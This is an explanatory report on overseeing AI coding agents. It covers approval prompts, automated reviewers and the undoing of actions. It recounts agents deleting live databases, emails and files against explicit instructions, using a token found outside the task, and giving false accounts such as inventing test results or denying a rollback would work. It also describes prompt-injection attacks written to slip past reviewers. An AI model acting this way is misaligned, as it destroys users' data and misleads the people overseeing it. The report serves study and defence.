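The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, and approving everything was probably the fastest way to finish. Developers protecting their own company's live database might catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and the testers weren't rushing to finish work of their own. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes didn't change.

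Anthropic's other comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

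Users had real systems at stake in these sessions, but they chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, and would then be more likely to have a serious accident in either mode. The flagging could also produce a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions involve serious harm, even though the two modes are equally safe.

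Manual approval doesn't mean that a person saw every command either, because many users have written broad rules that let commands through without a prompt. The comparison may still help a company choose a default, since it reflects how people use the two modes. It provides little evidence about an operator who has no such rules and reads every prompt.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it promotes auto mode partly by saying that teams using it produce more code. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests make people careless but noted that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Anthropic did have Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, write attacks designed to get past the reviewer.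 After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic had been more cautious about its reviewer in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer missed 17% of cases in a test on 52 real instances of overreach from staff sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, most of them presumably harmless.

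The 17% and the later 11% come from different sets of commands, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement. The testers' prompts showed something clearly dangerous, while the 52 cases came from an agent that went too far while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

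Anthropic collected these 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so people had already caught some of them. People doing their own work therefore sometimes refuse actions that an automated reviewer would let through. The sample doesn't measure how often employees notice overreach, because it excludes actions that nobody noticed. The March article says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. This is compatible with the August results, which concern what typical people do. But an operator may not know whether the person approving actions is careful or typical. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

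*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a wider gap in what the reviewer covers. The researchers collected 50 working sessions from six developers and ran the agents' 1,435 tool calls through several permission systems. They classed 291 calls as going beyond what the developer had already approved, including one in which an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six of the 291, or 2%. The researchers' own system caught 278, but it was built to apply their definition. Many of the calls that auto mode allowed were probably harmless, though the owner of the deleted folder would probably have wanted a prompt. The researchers don't regard the result as a flaw in auto mode, since it judges whether an action is dangerous and doesn't track the limits of earlier consent.

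OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer are similar to Anthropic's. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the operator under manual approval. The reviewer rejected seven of those 720, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, which left three interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues say that attackers misled the reviewer in tests and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

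### Can people decide in advance?

People who get tired of deciding on each action could instead write down their decisions once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach.

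One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged in advance, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They were then prompted about each action under an "ask" rule.

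The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group with the model's help. After Yan adjusted for differences between actions and for their order, the rule writers were 20 points behind the group that decided every action and 14.5 points behind the group with the model's help. Only the 20-point gap remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person but didn't reliably save time, because people also had to write them.

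The rules protected people so poorly mainly because they seldom settled anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When an "ask" rule brought up a prompt for overreach, they approved it 67% of the time. They approved every one of the seven actions more often than the other groups did:

| Overreach | Approved when asked about every action | Approved after a model flagged it | Approved under their own "ask" rule |
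|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

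Participants who most disliked an action may have chosen "never" and so avoided being asked, which could explain part of this difference. But if we count all 31 actions that "never" rules blocked as refusals, the approval rate is still 58%, well above the 40% in the group that decided every action. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already been careful, but we can't tell from Yan's experiment whether that is the reason.

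Participants may also have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. For example, a person who forbids all spending can't have the assistant book a ride to the airport. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information, where 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". In that category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, although participants didn't know this when they chose. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that stopped the least.

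An approval prompt can weaken a good automatic check. In the group with the model's help, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but people then approved 46% of them. Software that refused every flagged action would have blocked all seven, along with three actions that the user needed. Whether that would be better depends on the actions. Losing three useful errands may be worse than buying an unwanted lounge pass, but not worse than losing a database.

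Yan's participants risked no real money or data, and approving an action wasn't necessarily a mistake, since someone might welcome a call to the airport. Yan also recruited some people later for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. But among those who joined before that, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than the group that decided every action.

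The group that decided every action refused 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but two differences may help explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain words, so a participant who read "post publicly that you are travelling" knew what would happen. Also, seven in every 18 actions were overreach, whereas a tester might approve dozens of safe commands before seeing the only dangerous one.

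### Better prompts

Some dangerous approval requests look harmless however plainly they are worded, because the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hostile note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the user's instruction.

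The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them safe and half unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
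| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons described what the attachment contained and where it would go, with links to the steps that had produced it, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When the danger depended on a chain of several files, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised version and 7 of 30 with the log.

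The better prompts also took about twice as long to review as the short description, and people found them more demanding. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take more than six and a half hours. Operators can review a few actions a day this way, but not everything an agent does outside its sandbox. The volunteers also had an unusual reason to stay alert, since half of what they saw was unsafe.

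Software has to work out an action's consequence before it can show that consequence to anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test without participants. When they let the monitor block actions itself, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Software that has enough information to write an excellent approval prompt may often have enough to refuse the action without asking anyone.

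An approver could also judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system that rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. Such a system can run a command before the approver judges it, as long as none of the effects leave the system, as an email to a customer would.

Another approach is to let each approval cover more actions, within clear limits. In most tools, clicking "always allow" when an agent asks to search a sales folder also lets it use the same tool to search everywhere else. Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within that folder, and prompts the user again if the agent tries to exceed the limit. They tested it with 16 people, of whom three said they normally read prompts carefully and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts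 go away.

Participants gave standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions when they had the narrower choices, compared with 13.3% when "always allow" covered a whole tool. The system then allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking, because they fell within limits the person had set. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred this system. These results are encouraging because Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves. A person who has just seen a request for one folder can decide about that folder more easily than about "private information" in general. Participants could also write their own rules, and the system correctly enforced 45 of 48, failing on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

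Li and colleagues measured which permissions people gave, not whether they stopped more harm. A narrow permission limits the harm a careless click can do, but a person who clicks through the first prompt will probably click through the next one.

Better records of an agent's work might help people judge it, but they can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, a participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

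For the last study, the researchers designed a new display of the agent's finished work. It listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When they spotted a wrong answer, it took them about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met, even when the agent was wrong, which may have reassured people.

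In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable, especially when an earlier design summarised the work as a flowchart. An operator approving a risky command could make the same mistake. A sensible explanation of why the bookings table needs rebuilding does not show that the agent has connected to the right database. However, the participants were checking answers that the agent had already finished, and they could search the web to do so. Checking took about four minutes per answer, and few people will spend that long on an approval prompt.

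### Which decisions should a person make?

People seem to judge an agent's action best when they are deciding whether they want its result. Among Yan's participants who decided every action, 88% approved a harmless phone call, but 21% approved a public post about being away from home. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users see it before the agent starts. Operators also know what they meant to permit, which gives them an advantage over the automated reviewer in the cases where Anthropic found it weakest.

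People judge an agent's actions badly when they have to work out the result themselves from a command, a script or a long history, or when a single dangerous request comes after dozens of safe ones. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can examine every command. For the hundreds of routine commands in a coding session, it is very likely a better safeguard than a person clicking through prompts, even if the difference is smaller than Anthropic's experiment suggests.

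This suggests requiring approval for only a few actions and stating in each prompt what would be lost. The developer at the booking company can hardly judge a line of database code at the end of a long day, but can decide what to do if the prompt says that the agent is about to delete 40,000 live bookings and that the last backup is nine days old. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed. The software has to get these facts from the database and the backup system rather than from the agent, which may be wrong about both.

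None of these experiments tested an expert approving a rare, well-described action on a system they were responsible for. That is where Anthropic still recommends human review. The recommendation is reasonable, because such a person has the most knowledge and the most to lose, but it is based on that reasoning rather than on a measured success rate.

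## What happened when agents destroyed data, and who was held responsible?

PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database during a task on the test copy, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own a few days later.

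### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in the test environment when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. It set out to fix the problem without reporting it, by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files.

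To do that it needed a token, a string that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to let a program add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent put the token into a single request to Railway's API, which programs use to send the service commands. Railway's system carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation. Deleting the volume, which held the live database, took nine seconds.

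The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane hadn't known this. The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

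More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it later restored it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when Cooper took up the case. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is back with "all their data". Techzine, however, says that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months.

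The accounts probably conflict because of timing. Techzine's version matches Crane's first post and doesn't mention the later recovery, which Crane announced. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". The word "apparently" seems right, since Crane confirmed the recovery without saying that every record had come back.

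Abdelwahab doesn't say which kind of backup Railway used to recover the data. He writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, a Railway customer who had also lost a database, assumed that Railway had used a disaster backup and asked the company to check for one. Crane had been wrong about his backups twice, first in thinking that they would survive and then in thinking that nothing recent had.

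The founder and the provider also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including a project token tied to a single environment within one project. Both are partly right, because a project token limits where a program can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do, for example by letting it change web addresses but not delete storage. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

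"I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. He had believed that the token was harmless, the backups were separate and the agent would follow the safety rules he had written. Railway was also mistaken about its safeguards. Cooper first told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". If the token had been confined to the test environment, it would probably have stopped the request, and a recent backup with another company would have cut the loss to hours of bookings. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but the older API route that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

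### A freeze, an inbox and a mirror

A similar loss made news nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a service for creating and hosting software. According to his posts on X, he had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin believed the freeze was binding, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would introduce separate databases for development and live use, which would have protected the real records from the agent's mistake.

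Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had for weeks let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, manage a small test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this won her trust on small tasks. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

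LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that it still fits within what the model can process. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, but the real one triggered it, and the shortened version apparently no longer contained the instruction to wait. According to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had wrongly assumed that weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox showed what would happen on a large one. Permission to read but not delete would have stayed in force through any amount of compaction, because it doesn't depend on the text the model is processing.

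The fourth case, from September 2026, rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer had asked Claude Code for 11 repairs to software for analysing old stock-option prices. Ten went well. The last required rebuilding a test copy called "mirror", so that the agent could try changes without touching the originals.

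The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to a folder somewhere else, in this case to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of shortcut, but not against junctions. The script followed the junctions out of the mirror and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 that should have been kept.

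The developer wrongly believed that the mirror was separate from the live project. The project's history was in Git, a system that records earlier versions of files, but the Git data sat on the same computer and the script deleted much of it. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes between a local Git history and an independent backup. A copy on another machine would have saved nearly everything. Claude Code's built-in undo would not have restored the files because, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out, it covers changes made with the agent's editing tools but not deletions by shell commands.

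### Patterns in 290 reports

Four stories are too few to show which failures are typical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers a wider sample of 290 reports about 13 products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, then reviewed its labels.

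Among the incidents and attacks, agents overwrote files (44%) slightly more often than they deleted them (39%), and the rest were leaks of secrets such as passwords. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, as it did with the mirror. When the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took a lot of work to repair.

The causes resemble those in the four cases. In 50 reports, the model took on roughly the right task but went too far. One agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 27, the model misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Agents failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working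 text during a long session, as seems to have happened in Yue's case. Using a model that follows instructions better would not fix that, because the model would no longer have the instruction.

Restrictions in the surrounding program often had gaps. In 77 reports, the program restricted the agent's built-in file tools, but the agent could get the same result through the shell, where those restrictions didn't apply. Restrictions could also be so tight that people removed them. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

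These reports can't show how often agents destroy data. To get from published reports to a failure rate, someone would need two more numbers:

$$\text{failures per session} = \frac{\text{published failures}}{\text{share of failures published} \times \text{number of sessions}}$$

If people ran 100 million agent sessions in those two years and published one damaging failure in ten, the 158 incidents would mean damage in about one session in 63,000. If they published one in 10,000, it would be about one session in 63. Nobody knows what share of damaging failures was published, and the number of sessions isn't public.

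Comparisons between products have the same problem. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but 205 of the 290 came from GitHub issues, the public fault lists that accompany many software projects, so products whose users complain there will look worse. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so 40% is probably too high as a share of all losses. The 83% of users who noticed the harm at once is almost certainly too high as well, because people can't report damage they never discover. Newspapers select even more strongly, since they don't cover agents that do routine tasks correctly, such as tidying a folder. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished television season.

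The collection can establish that a kind of failure exists and how it happens, which is enough for a builder deciding whether to guard against it.

### What a "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. According to its answer, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had checked nothing. The answer included the line "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent "on the record", and many of the headlines led with it.

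The agent's answer to Crane is much weaker evidence than a human confession. The model received the conversation so far, including the commands and their results, and produced a likely continuation. It had no record of the computation that had selected the deletion command. It could therefore restate the log and supply a plausible motive, and both would sound equally confident. Crane's question also assumed that the agent was at fault, and developers train these models to be agreeable. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that nobody should expect a chatbot to apportion fault accurately, and adds that such a forceful apology would make the article's writer suspect that the mistake was the user's.

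Parts of the confession are misleading. The only safety rule about destructive actions that it quotes forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. The text that Crane published also omits the location of the backups and the token, without which the agent couldn't have deleted anything. Anyone who relied on the confession to diagnose the failure would write stricter instructions but leave the token where it was.

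Agents sometimes make false statements after a failure. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data, but he then recovered it. In the study of 290 reports, among cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. The agent that emptied the live project behind the mirror told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something. That message was useful because it described an effect, which the developer could check by looking at the disk, rather than a motive, which the developer couldn't check.

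Experiments would be better evidence of the cause. An investigator could rebuild the PocketOS test environment with invented data and give the agent the same task 100 times, with the token in the folder for only half the runs. Further runs could add a rule that mentions storage volumes. If the agent still tried to delete the volume, the wording of the rules wasn't the main problem. No one seems to have run such a test, so why the agent chose deletion remains unknown. How the deletion succeeded is well established, because Crane and Railway agree on the request, the token and the missing delay.

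### Who took the blame

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't work. He also blamed Railway, whose failures he considered arguably worse because they affected every customer. He contacted lawyers, but put off discussing the responsibility of the model's maker. Cooper described the incident as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, which places the fault with the customer, though Railway also changed its own product. Readers on social media blamed Crane for giving an agent so much access. According to Information Age, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as the developer.

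Blaming a single cause seems to be a mistake in most cases. The study of 290 reports found a cause in the model in 168 of them, in the surrounding program in 218 and in the user's review of requests in 105, an average of about 1.7 causes per report. The count is biased because the study excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can be held responsible for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts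 focused more on the errors of operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

Two things must be true for the idea to fit: the operator had little control, and the operator took most of the blame anyway.

| Case | What the operator could have done | What the operator could hardly foresee or change | Who took most of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep a recent backup elsewhere; keep the token out of the agent's reach | The API deleted volumes without delay | Divided between Crane, Railway and Cursor |
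| Replit | Keep a copy of the data outside Replit | The agent worked on the live database | Replit, which apologised |
| Deleted email | Withhold permission to delete | Compaction would drop the instruction | Yue, by her own account too |
| 48,000 files | Keep a copy on another machine | The script would follow junctions | The developer |

The Replit case doesn't fit this pattern, because the company accepted the blame. The PocketOS case fits only partly. Crane had less control than he thought, but he had a large audience, and within days he had his data back and Railway had changed its product. He told ABC News that he remained "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it daily. The rental firms' staff had the least control. They had never chosen to use an agent, but they still had to do the emergency work.

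*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Reddit users mostly blamed the developer in the mirror case for having no remote copy. This criticism conflates the error with the size of the loss. Any developer can arrange a remote copy, and one who doesn't can fairly be held responsible for losing months of work instead of an afternoon's. But the agent wrote the faulty script, and few people would have noticed that its safeguard against one kind of Windows shortcut didn't cover another. The engineer Alexey Grigorev faced similar criticism after his Claude Code session destroyed a live website and a database with years of course records, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, faulted him for not limiting the agent's permissions and for assuming that it would understand a set-up that a junior administrator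 wouldn't have understood either.

Yue fits best in one respect, because she took the blame for a program that had lost her instruction. But she chose to connect it to her real inbox.

Elish's idea probably matters more for people who don't appear in these cases. Lemkin and Crane ran their own businesses, and all four operators could decide how to set up their agents. An employee whose manager chose the agent, set its permissions and requires someone to click "approve" has far less control. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that relies on such approvals can attribute each decision to a specific person, even if the approvals provide little protection.

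People also evade responsibility by blaming the agent. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox at a technology congress in March 2026 and warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company says that the algorithm did it. Calling an agent "rogue" can have the same effect. An agent can't pay compensation or change Railway's API, so blaming only the agent doesn't lead to either.

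### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with part of this problem in Article 14, on human oversight. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it puts the first duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

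- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these rules make it harder to count an untrained employee responding to a stream of prompts as oversight. However, earlier research on automation found that knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it.

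Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that repairs a booking database or sorts email isn't normally high-risk, so the article probably wouldn't have covered any of the four cases even if it had been in force.

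A stop button that worked from a phone would probably have saved some of Yue's emails, because she saw the deletions happening but had to run to her computer to stop them. It would have helped less with the mirror script, which deleted more than 500 files a second, or with Crane's database, which was gone in nine seconds. When agents act this fast, it matters more that the overseer can reverse an action than that they can interrupt it.

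## Which agent actions can be undone, and how?

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on what it changed, what somebody saved beforehand and who has seen the result since. Reading an error log changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. An edited file can be restored if somebody kept a copy of the original. A refund offsets a card payment, although both stay on the statement. If an agent deletes the only copy of a photograph, nobody can recover it.

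### Degrees of reversibility

Two groups of researchers have turned these differences into formal classes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort them into five:

| What recovery requires | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading a log |
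| Restoring the earlier state | Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| A further action that offsets the effect | Compensable | R2, compensable | Booking a flight that the airline will cancel for a known fee |
| A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system |
| Nothing suffices | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting data that exists nowhere else |

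Zhai and colleagues call their safest class of actions "idempotent", which is misleading. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and their formal condition requires only this. Deleting a file meets that condition, since a second deletion changes nothing further. Builders should instead test whether an action leaves the world unchanged, which is how Zhai and colleagues describe the class in words.

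The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. Which classification is right depends on the mistake. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time, but not for a confidential price list sent to a competitor.

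Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio for a whole task:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tools in the idempotent or reversible classes}}{\text{number of tools available for the task}}$$

Suppose an agent that arranges business trips has eight tools. Two only read information (searching for flights and checking a calendar), and two make changes the agent can exactly reverse (drafting an itinerary and filling in an expense sheet). Three are compensable (booking a flight, reserving a hotel room and emailing a client), and one pays a non-refundable deposit. The ratio is 4/8, or 0.5.

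A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a safer agent, because the ratio counts tools instead of actions. If the builder adds eight more search tools, the ratio rises to 12/16, or 0.75, but the deposit is as hard to get back as before. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* that are costly or impossible to reverse. With the original eight tools, that means at least 20 in a run of 40. The inference holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it searches 36 times and then makes three bookings and a payment, only four of its 40 actions are costly or impossible to reverse.

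Estimates of how common irreversible actions are vary widely. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools (21%) in their draft registry in R4, whereas Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. The two estimates cover different tools and use different definitions. But the first counts tools and the second counts calls, so a gap like this would also appear if agents rarely used their dangerous tools.

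### The same action in different surroundings

Deleting a project folder is a nuisance if another machine has last night's copy, but it can be irreversible if the only backup was inside the folder. PocketOS's backups, for example, were inside the volume that its agent deleted.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is acting already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log that lists a table's old contents meets the first condition, but the agent may fail the second if only an administrator can write to the table.

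Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor, and all three recovered it from a page that had saved every change on the computer. A builder therefore can't tell from the command name "close tab" alone whether the text can be recovered.

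Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon someone tries. If an email service holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it, the sender can cancel within that time and the recipient never receives it. Some office systems can even remove a message after delivery, but a recipient who has already read it will still know what it said.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret either, but the secret can sometimes be made worthless. If an agent publishes a database password, the company can change the password so that the old one no longer works, but anyone who copied the data before the change still has it. Other secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced. Waghmare and Sufi let builders move an action to a lower class if the builders record a reason, such as a reliable backup, but don't allow this for disclosures.

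### Going back to a checkpoint

The simplest way to reverse an agent's work is to save the system's state at intervals and return to a saved state when something goes wrong. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and returning to one is a rollback. An agent's rollback needs to restore both the files it has changed and the conversation from which the model produces its next action.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that handles both. It works in this order:

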